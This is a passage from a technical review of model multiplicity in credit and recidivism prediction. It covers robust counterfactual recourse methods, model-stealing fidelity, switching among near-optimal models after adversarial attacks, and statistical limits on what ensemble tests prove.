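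| FICO, ElliCE | 1.00 (3.53) | 1.00 (4.91) | 1.00 (5.06) |
| FICO, interval abstractions | 1.00 (4.00) | 1.00 (5.67) | 0.96 (5.70) |
| FICO, T:Rex | 0.83 (3.12) | 0.01 (3.07) | 0.00 (2.77) |
| Diabetes, ElliCE | 0.98 (2.15) | 0.99 (3.05) | 0.98 (3.22) |
| Diabetes, T:Rex | 0.94 (2.47) | 0.90 (4.18) | 0.94 (4.18) |
| Diabetes, ROAR | 0.86 (1.86) | 0.40 (1.86) | 0.31 (1.86) |
| Diabetes, PROPLACE | 0.48 (2.01) | 0.19 (2.01) | 0.08 (2.01) |
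| Wine, T:Rex | 0.88 (3.25) | 0.93 (3.25) | 0.90 (3.25) |
| Parkinson's, T:Rex | 0.58 (1.06) | 0.99 (1.06) | 0.99 (1.06) |
| Parkinson's, ROAR | 0.59 (1.90) | 0.85 (1.90) | 0.85 (1.90) |

T:Rex's scores on FICO fell sharply under dropout and AWP, but the distance of its counterfactuals also differed between the tests. ROAR on Diabetes is a cleaner comparison because its average distance is identical in all three tests, which suggests that the same counterfactuals were tested against each ensemble. Its robustness score fell from 0.86 against retraining to 0.40 against dropout and 0.31 against AWP, so dropout and AWP were much harder tests. However, the scores varied a lot between folds, with spreads of 0.28 for dropout and 0.26 for AWP.

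This ordering does not always hold. On the Diabetes data, T:Rex scored 0.94, 0.90 and 0.94, although its counterfactuals for dropout and AWP were much further from the original cases. On the wine data, retraining was the hardest test for T:Rex at the same distance. On the Parkinson's data, the order reversed, with over 40% of T:Rex's counterfactuals failing against retrained networks and only about 1% failing against either of the other ensembles.

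The reversal probably occurs because a new seed can lead to a separate solution, as in the image experiments, while noise and gradient steps stay near the base network. The loss limit may also contribute. If the base network fits the data closely, ten per cent of its training objective is a small amount, which leaves little room for noise and gradient steps. A lender has to run all three ensembles to find out which is the hardest test for its own model.

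ElliCE scored at or near 1.00 in most of the network experiments, but it needed longer changes to do so. On FICO, the average distance was 3.53 for retraining and 5.06 for AWP, which is 43% longer. The distances differ because Turbal and colleagues tuned each method's level of caution for each test, using separate validation cases. The three scores of 1.00 therefore come from three different sets of recommended changes, and the shorter changes that survived retraining might not have survived AWP.

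The tuning also favours high scores in general, because the validation cases, though different people, appear to have faced the same ensemble as the test cases. A real lender would have to choose its level of caution before knowing the next model. Turbal and colleagues recommend setting ElliCE's ε at or slightly above the margin one expects to face, and suggest starting with a 10% rise in loss if that margin is unknown. They also ran a test in which the retrained networks learned from a separate half of the data, which is closer to what happens when a lender retrains on new customers. ElliCE matched or beat the other methods in that test.

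COMPAS was the hardest dataset. ElliCE's counterfactuals for networks scored 1.00 against retraining, 0.81 against dropout and 0.43 against AWP. When Turbal and colleagues added a larger stabilising term to $H$, which makes the ellipsoid rounder, the dropout and AWP scores also rose to about 1.00, but the counterfactuals required slightly larger changes to the input. For logistic regression, ElliCE scored 0.50 against both dropout and AWP, with a spread of 0.50 between folds. This would happen if nearly all the counterfactuals worked in two folds and nearly none in the other two.

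The loss limit may be too loose for this dataset, as it probably was in Hsu and Calmon's COMPAS experiment. If the base model's objective is above 0.63, a 10% margin admits a model that scores everyone just under the cut-off and so refuses everyone. No advice can then work under every near-optimal model, and a robustness score near 1.00 would only mean that the ensemble did not include that model.

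(For logistic regression, retraining is no real test. The training algorithm is deterministic and produces the same model every time, so every method in the free search scored perfectly.)

ElliCE is usually faster than competing methods because it calculates and inverts $H$ only once per model. Using real cases as counterfactuals on FICO, it took 1.8 seconds for a whole validation set, compared with 7 seconds for T:Rex and 242 for interval abstractions. T:Rex was faster in the free search for the Parkinson's networks, although Turbal and colleagues call ElliCE consistently faster. T:Rex took 26 seconds there and ElliCE took 112, or only 1.4 with the larger stabilising term.

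### Advice from several models at once

The robustness score assumes that one model makes the decision and that another may replace it. A lender could instead let several models vote. Jiang, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity*, describe an unemployed 33-year-old with a low credit rating who applies for a loan. Two of the bank's three models reject the application, so a majority vote rejects it too, but the vote doesn't show what advice to give the applicant. A counterfactual made for one model typically fails for others, and advice that works for all of them is harder to follow.

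Jiang and colleagues propose choosing the decision and the advice together. Their method, which borrows from the formal theory of argumentation, treats each model and each counterfactual as an argument. Two models conflict if they decide differently about the applicant, and a model conflicts with a counterfactual that wouldn't change its decision. The method picks a group of models and counterfactuals that don't conflict with one another. In the loan example, the group could contain the two models that refuse the applicant, together with advice that works for both. The advice doesn't have to work for the third model, which already approves the applicant. The user can also state preferences between models, for example for a fairer one.

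### Stolen models

A stolen copy is another kind of replacement. An attacker trains a substitute on the original model's outputs to make it behave the same way. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two models make the same decision. Baltz and colleagues tested whether high fidelity makes the models interchangeable.

They used 60% of each dataset to train the original, 20% for the attack and 20% for testing. They made two substitutes per dataset, one with Knockoff Nets, an attack that adapts its queries as it goes, and one by training on the probabilities that the original returns. The tasks covered US census data, medical images and the sentiment of financial news, and each substitute had the same architecture as its original. They then built dropout ensembles around each substitute. The table shows ambiguity at dropout rates up to 0.03:

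| Task | Fidelity | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Employment (census) | about 94% or more | 28% to 65% |
| Income over $50,000 (census) | mostly above 85% | 20% to 74% |
| Staying in the same home (census) | above 94% | 40% to 100% |
| Eye scans, probability attack | 92% to 93% | 73% to 79% |
| Financial news | 92% to 94% | 14% to 32% |

High fidelity can occur together with high ambiguity. If two copies each match the original on 96% of inputs, they can differ from each other on at most 8%. Fidelity therefore limits discrepancy, which was below 4.4% on the chest X-rays. It does not limit ambiguity in this way, because ambiguity counts every input on which at least one of up to 5,000 copies gives a different decision. If each copy changes 4% of decisions and different copies change different ones, a large ensemble can reach any level of ambiguity.

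The ambiguity of up to 100% for the home-moving task is still odd, because discrepancy was close to zero. Noise around one network would normally keep changing decisions about the same borderline cases. Ambiguity could reach 100% only if thousands of noisy copies each changed a few decisions about different people, until everyone in the test data was affected.

Baltz and colleagues define Rashomon Capacity as 2 raised to a power, so it can't be below 1, but they report values such as 0.37 to 0.48 for the eye scans. These are probably the exponents, which would make the Capacity about 1.29 to 1.40.

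They also used four standard measures of group fairness to compare how the copies treated Black and White people in the census data. On the income and employment tasks, the gaps between the two groups varied noticeably from copy to copy, although the copies had similar fidelity. An attacker who checks only fidelity could therefore end up with a model that distributes its mistakes differently from the original.

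The experiment supports the modest conclusion that matching the original on average doesn't determine how the substitute treats each person. It provides less direct evidence about what attackers would obtain, since they would deploy the substitute itself, not a noisy copy. Repeating the theft with new seeds and queries would test that, but Baltz and colleagues ran each attack once per dataset. They suggest that their figures are conservative because dropout explores only the neighbourhood of one substitute, but that holds only for copies that meet a loss limit.

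### Switching models after an attack

Unlike advice, an attack on a model should not survive a change of model. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026; Ethan Hsu, not the Hsiang Hsu of the dropout study) studied a defence based on this in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. When someone finds small changes to inputs that fool the deployed model, its owner switches to another near-optimal model. They call this reactive robustness.

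Switching helps only if the new model disagrees with the old one on the attacked inputs. Let $H_{S'}(f,\hat f)$ be the share of attacked inputs on which the new model $f$ and the old model $\hat f$ disagree, and let $L_{S'}$ be the error rate on those inputs. Then

$$|L_{S'}(f)-L_{S'}(\hat f)|\le H_{S'}(f,\hat f).$$

If an attack makes the old model wrong on 70% of the inputs and the new model disagrees with the old one on only 10% of the attacked inputs, the new model is wrong on at least 60%. For linear classifiers, the attack's effect on the new model depends on the angle between the two models' weight vectors. An attack that shifts the old model's score as much as possible has half the effect on the score of a model at 60 degrees to it, and none at 90 degrees. If a near-optimal model only shifts the decision boundary without rotating it, the angle is zero and the attack keeps its full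 effect on the score.

Hsu, Chen and colleagues tested whether an attack on one model also works on others in its Rashomon set. They used sparse decision trees on six datasets, because the program TreeFARMS can list the whole Rashomon set of such trees. The average set size ranged from about 100,000 to 1.5 million trees. They attacked the best tree in each set and measured the accuracy of all the others on the attacked data. Trees whose predictions on normal data differed more from the best tree's were generally more accurate under attack. The rank correlation was above 0.7 on four datasets and weaker on the Adult income and bank marketing data, possibly because the trees there were less diverse.

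The same diversity also reduces privacy. In another experiment, they trained trees on 100 records and gave up to 200 of the near-optimal trees to an algorithm that reconstructs training data. It recovered the records more accurately from trees that differed a lot than from trees similar to the best one. When they released evenly spaced selections of trees, larger selections contained a tree that resisted the attack better, but they also revealed more about the training data. They report a similar trade-off for small neural networks. The gain in robustness is partly automatic because they counted only the best tree in each selection, and the best of 100 trees will tend to beat the best of ten. In practice, the owner would still have to identify that tree.

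They also prove a result relevant to lenders that retrain on newer data. If two datasets of $n$ cases differ in at most $K$ of them, every model in the Rashomon set for one dataset is in the set for the other once ε, measured in error rate, rises by $2K/n$. The increase is $2K/n$ because changing $K$ cases can raise a model's error by at most $K/n$ and lower the best possible error by at most $K/n$. If a bank replaces 100 of its 10,000 records, widening ε by two percentage points is enough to keep every model from the original set. The bound doesn't carry over directly to ElliCE, which measures ε in cross-entropy, because a single confident mistake can raise that loss by far more than $1/n$.

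Nobody can list all the near-optimal networks the way TreeFARMS lists near-optimal trees, so the owner of an attacked network would have to choose a replacement from an empirical Rashomon set. By the inequality above, a dropout copy that nearly always agrees with the attacked network would be wrong on nearly all the same inputs. A retrained network is probably a better candidate, but Hsu, Chen and colleagues note that attacks often transfer between models. The owner would therefore need to test the replacement on the attacked inputs before relying on it.

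## What a passed or failed test shows

Suppose the bank tells applicant 4 that an extra $5,000 of income would lead to approval, and every network in its evaluator ensemble approves the changed application. The bank would like to say that every near-optimal network would approve it. That claim needs three premises:

1. Every network in the ensemble belongs to the Rashomon set.
2. Every network in the ensemble approves the changed application.
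3. No near-optimal network outside the ensemble refuses it.

The bank can check premises 1 and 2 by measuring losses and scores. It can't check premise 3 this way, because the set contains infinitely many networks that the bank has never seen.

### One refusal is a proof

A failed test needs much less support than a passed one. A single network in the ensemble that rejects the changed application and has a loss of at most 0.520 disproves the claim about every near-optimal network. This holds whether the bank found that network by retraining, dropout noise or adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), and even if the bank would never deploy it.

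The network must belong to the Rashomon set. If an AWP search records a network one step after it crosses the loss limit, that network is outside the set. Comparing losses with the wrong reference model or on different data can also admit networks that don't belong. The network needs the same architecture too. DIVERSE's networks have it, because multiplying a unit's signal by one number and adding another has the same effect as changing the unit's weights and bias. If a decision tree refused the applicant, that would prove nothing about neural networks, though it would matter to the applicant if the bank were about to switch to trees.

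A failure also doesn't show how common refusals are. The network that refuses could be one in four or one in 5,000.

To turn a pass into a proof, the bank would have to establish premise 3 separately. Singh and Castillo (2026) make this distinction in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, where they measure how often 78 models for predicting reoffending agree. They call the agreement "procedural" because it is a property of how they trained the models. "Existential" multiplicity concerns whether any model in the Rashomon set could reverse one person's prediction, and settling that requires a certificate for that person.

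Their models are scoring rules with whole-number points, so a mixed integer solver could in principle either find a rule that reverses the prediction or prove that none exists. They leave this to future work, and it might be slow, since their solver hadn't proved after four hours that it had found the rule with the lowest error. For neural networks, the closest substitute is ElliCE's worst-case formula, which covers only an ellipsoid of last-layer weights.

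### What a hundred approvals support

A pass against retrained networks does support a claim about the next retrained network. As the case for retraining showed, if 100 independent runs all approve, the bank can be 95% confident that the next qualifying run has less than a 3% chance of refusing. The exact limit is $1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 0.0295$, the chance of refusal at which 100 approvals in a row would happen one time in 20. With $m$ networks it is $1-0.05^{1/m}$, or roughly $3/m$ when $m$ is large:

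| Retrained networks, all approving | Highest plausible chance that the next one refuses |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The 600 retraining runs on the credit approval data produced the two smallest ensembles, at ε = 0.001 and ε = 0.004. Passing a test against only two networks shows almost nothing.

The calculation covers one piece of advice, which the bank must choose without looking at the 100 networks. If the bank instead tests advice for 200 applicants and wants a guarantee for every piece that passes, it can divide the 5% among the 200 tests, which gives $1-(0.05/200)^{1/100}$, or about 8%. The guarantee also does not cover a bank that retrains on newer data.

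A bank should retrain the same kind of model it deploys. Some lenders average several networks, which is more stable than using a single network. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) reports the share of test cases on which 24 separately trained models did not all agree. On German credit data, the share was 57% for single networks and 15.5% for averages of 20 networks. On the Adult income data, it was 8.7% and 2.2%. A lender that deploys an average of 20 networks should therefore build its evaluator ensemble from other averages of 20, because testing against single networks would make its advice look more fragile than it is.

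The same formula works for dropout copies, but there it limits the chance that another noisy copy of the same network refuses. If all 2,100 copies approve, the limit is about 0.14%. This is lower than the 3% from retraining, but it doesn't apply to the bank's next model, because the bank doesn't produce that model by adding noise to the current one.

AWP gives no such limit. Its networks aren't random draws from a distribution, so the bank can't use 100 approvals to estimate the chance of a refusal. The approvals show only that 100 searches ended at networks that approve. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard the bank searched for a network that refuses.

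### Aiming the search at the advice

A targeted search, which lowers the score of the changed application itself as in Hsu and Calmon, is a stricter test than the ElliCE variant, which probably only raises the training loss. In the ridge regression example, the loss-raising search hardly changed the prediction for the input (0, 1), while the targeted search changed it by 0.50. Advice that clears the threshold by 0.10 on such an input would pass the loss-raising test but fail the targeted one.

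Turbal and colleagues' formula for the last-layer weights within the ellipsoid that give an application its lowest score is a good starting point for the targeted search, and it works for advice from any method. Because the ellipsoid is only an approximation, an evaluator could build the network with those weights and measure its true loss. If the loss is too high, moving the weights part of the way back towards the base network brings it under the limit. If the network still refuses the application, this proves that the advice fails for at least one near-optimal network.

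Each piece of advice needs one search, since only the score for the desired decision has to fall. A held-out quarter of the FICO credit data has almost 2,400 cases, so comparing several methods on all of them would take thousands of searches. Testing 100 random pieces of advice from each method would be practical and would still estimate each method's failure rate. Passing the test would not prove that a piece of advice works for every network in the set, since the search could have missed one that does not give the desired decision.

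### Which models should count

Researchers disagree about whether a refusal by an artificially built network should matter. Some would count only models that ordinary development would plausibly produce. Hsu, Chen and colleagues focus on the near-optimal models that institutions already generate through random seeds, parameter searches and fairness constraints, because regulators and auditors may ask to see and compare them. Frohnapfel and colleagues take the same view with their ensembles of varied models.

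The best argument for this view is that, when networks are very flexible, the full set includes some that have memorised a different answer for almost any one person. If all of these count, nearly everyone's decision is arbitrary and nearly all advice fails, so the test can't distinguish a borderline applicant from one whom every trained network would approve.

Singh and Castillo's study suggests that disagreement among models an institution might deploy can be much smaller than the worst case. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to help assess inmates' risk of reoffending. Using data on 17,542 releases, they built scoring rules whose training error was within 0.01 of a reference rule's. They kept the 78 rules that also had nearly the smallest gaps in error rates between groups. On 1,881 people released in 2019, two rules picked at random agreed on 91%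 of predictions, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of the people, even though the points they gave to each feature varied considerably.

They also prove how low the agreement could have been. If $r$ of $K$ rules are wrong about a person, $r(K-r)$ pairs of rules disagree. Averaged over everyone, this is largest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible, which gives

$$\text{average agreement}\;\ge\;1-\frac{\mu(K-\mu)-\delta(1-\delta)}{K(K-1)/2},$$

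where μ is the average number of rules that are wrong about a person and δ is the fractional part of μ. The four linear classifiers of Marx and colleagues, each wrong on a different quarter of the points, reach this limit. With $K=4$ and μ = 1, three of the six pairs disagree on every point, so agreement is 50%. For 78 rules that are each wrong 35% of the time, about the error rate of Singh and Castillo's baseline rules on the test data, the limit is about 54%.

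The rules agree so often partly because they make the same mistakes, so their high agreement isn't evidence that the predictions were right. If two rules are each wrong about 35% of people and disagree about 9%, they are both wrong about roughly 30%.

On the other view, every model within the loss limit counts, since the data give no reason to reject it. The bank chooses the training procedure. A hundred networks may agree because they share an architecture and an optimiser, and the applicant can fairly ask why those choices should decide the matter. Institutions also search for models with particular properties. Singh and Castillo found their rules by having a solver look for fair ones, and Hsu, Chen and colleagues describe owners who switch to a near-optimal model that behaves better on flagged inputs. Someone with worse motives could search for a model that refuses a particular person.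 *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) warns that a person is open to "adversarial cherry-picking" whenever any near-optimal model disagrees with the best one. A search can easily find such a model even if random training would very rarely produce it.

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) shows how easily the narrower collection of models can stand in for the full set. The researchers fine-tuned language models many times from different seeds and, for each task, treated 100 whose test error was within 0.03 of the best as the Rashomon set. They then drew smaller ensembles from these 100 to decide which predictions a human should review, based on how far the ensemble's average score was from 0.5, minus a penalty if the scores changed when the input changed slightly. On a paraphrase recognition task,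 about 40% of a single network's errors went through without review, compared with about 25% for averages of three networks and 15% for the average of all 100.

Most of the improvement came from the first ten networks, so small ensembles reproduce the behaviour of the 100 quite well. But the small ensembles are subsets of the 100, so an ensemble of all 100 would match them exactly. The experiment therefore can't show whether the 100 resemble the near-optimal networks that fine-tuning never produced.

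Their theorem assumes that, for the input in question, every near-optimal model's score lies within some distance $s$ of the average score. If the average is further than $s$ from the cut-off, all the models must make the same decision, so the theorem assumes what the bank wanted to prove. The numerical guarantee is also weak. One of its error terms is $2e^{-Mt^2/(8s^2)}$ for $M$ networks and a tolerance $t$ in the consistency score. With 100 networks and the tolerance of 0.01 used in the experiments, that term falls below 5% only if $s$ is at most about 0.018. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is conservative and use the theorem to show that the scores converge, not to set thresholds.

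The two views suit different questions. An applicant who follows the bank's advice wants to know whether the next model will approve them, which depends on the models the bank is likely to train. An applicant who has been refused may instead want to know whether the data required the refusal, which depends on all near-optimal models. For a flexible network, the answer to this second question will usually be no.

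Singh and Castillo suggest a way to answer the second complaint that doesn't depend on what training happens to produce. Their rules also had to satisfy requirements that anyone could defend to an inmate. For example, progress in rehabilitation could not raise the risk score. They suggest these requirements may partly explain the high agreement. A bank could do the same by excluding any network that lowers an applicant's score when income rises, if it states the requirement before testing.

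They also propose giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the 78 rules assigns. On the test data, this wrongly flagged 28% of those who did not reoffend, compared with 43% for the baseline rules. It missed 31% of those who did, compared with 17%. The policy depends on a limited pool of rules, because each added rule can lower someone's score but never raise it. With a complete Rashomon set of flexible networks, it could rate almost everyone as low risk.

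Another option is to list the models that count. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) defines a "competing set", a specified finite collection of similarly accurate models that may come from different model classes. A bank can test its advice against every model in such a set, so a pass proves that the advice works for all of them. But the result covers only those models, and the bank has to justify its choice of them.

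### Judging membership on the test data

Eerlings and colleagues call the dropout method's estimates potentially optimistic, because it selects copies on the same test data that it reports on.

An invented example shows how this could happen. The credit approval test set has 164 people. Suppose a noisy copy changes eight decisions, and each change has a 70% chance of turning a right answer into a wrong one. In the long run, the copy is then about two percentage points less accurate than the reference network. It stays within a one-point limit on the test set if at most four of the eight changes are for the worse, which happens about 19% of the time. An ensemble that draws on thousands of such copies will contain many that pass by chance, and these will appear to match the reference network on the only data anyone reports.

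If the set is defined on those 164 people, the lucky copies do belong to it, and a failure against one is still a proof. But it is a mistake to describe them as equally good on new applicants. The same objection applies to Banerjee and colleagues, who judge membership by test error. On their paraphrase task, which has 408 evaluation cases, a margin of 0.03 allows 12 extra errors.

If researchers judge membership on validation data, as in DIVERSE, they can still admit networks that scored well by chance. They should therefore also report the test loss of the networks they admit, which would help identify these networks and show how many of the disagreements come from networks that are worse on new cases.

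### Tuning to the evaluator

Turbal and colleagues appear to have tuned each method on the same ensemble they used to evaluate it, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the methods would work for a bank that doesn't know its next model. They gave each method roughly the same time, up to eight hours per fold, and stopped tuning as soon as the robustness score reached 1. If the search runs from mild settings to cautious ones, stopping at the first perfect score also favours advice that only just works for the networks in that ensemble.

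For retrained networks, the effect of trying many settings is easy to limit. Suppose the bank tries 80 levels of caution on one applicant's advice and keeps the first that all 100 networks approve. ElliCE's grid had up to about 80 settings. Dividing the 5% error probability among the 80 attempts raises the limit on the next network's chance of refusing from 3.0% to 7.1%. A better option is to tune on 100 networks and then test the final advice once on 100 networks trained from new seeds, which restores the 3.0% limit.

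Advice tuned against dropout copies of a network may pass a test on new copies of that network but fail on a network in another loss basin, so testing with new seeds isn't enough if the next model is of a different kind. Researchers could check for this by tuning each method on one type of ensemble and testing it on the other two.

### Margins on different scales

Two papers can both report results at ε = 0.03 and be testing very different sets of models:

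| Study | What ε measures | Data that decide membership | Values of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Calmon | Increase in loss | Test | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* | Increase in loss | Test | Up to 0.04 on the small tabular datasets |
| Eerlings and colleagues | Increase in loss | Validation | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Turbal and colleagues | Increase in the training objective, including a penalty on large weights | Training | Up to 0.1, with tables at 10% of the base model's objective |
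| Singh and Castillo | Increase in the share of wrong predictions | Training | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Increase in the share of wrong predictions | Test | 0.03 |

No formula converts an error margin into a cross-entropy margin. Suppose a network makes three more mistakes per 100 cases than the reference model. If each mistake lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.51 to 0.49, the average cross-entropy rises by only 0.0012. If each lowers it from 0.95 to 0.05, the average rises by 0.088. The first rise is within a cross-entropy margin of 0.01, while the second is almost nine times that margin.

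The simplest remedy is to report the highest loss and lowest accuracy among each ensemble's members, alongside the reference model's loss and accuracy. It also helps to compare ε with the gap between the reference model's loss and that of a model that gives everyone the same score, since this gap measures how much the reference model has learned. If half the bank's applicants repay, a constant score of 0.5 has a cross-entropy of 0.693. Model A's loss is 0.500, so the gap is 0.193, and an ε of 0.02 is about 10% of it.

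The same comparison works for error rates. In Singh and Castillo's training data, always predicting that people will reoffend is wrong in 45% of cases and the baseline rules are wrong in 24%, so a margin of 0.01 is about 5% of the gap. In Hsu and Calmon's COMPAS experiment, a margin of 0.05 was probably nearly four times the corresponding gap.
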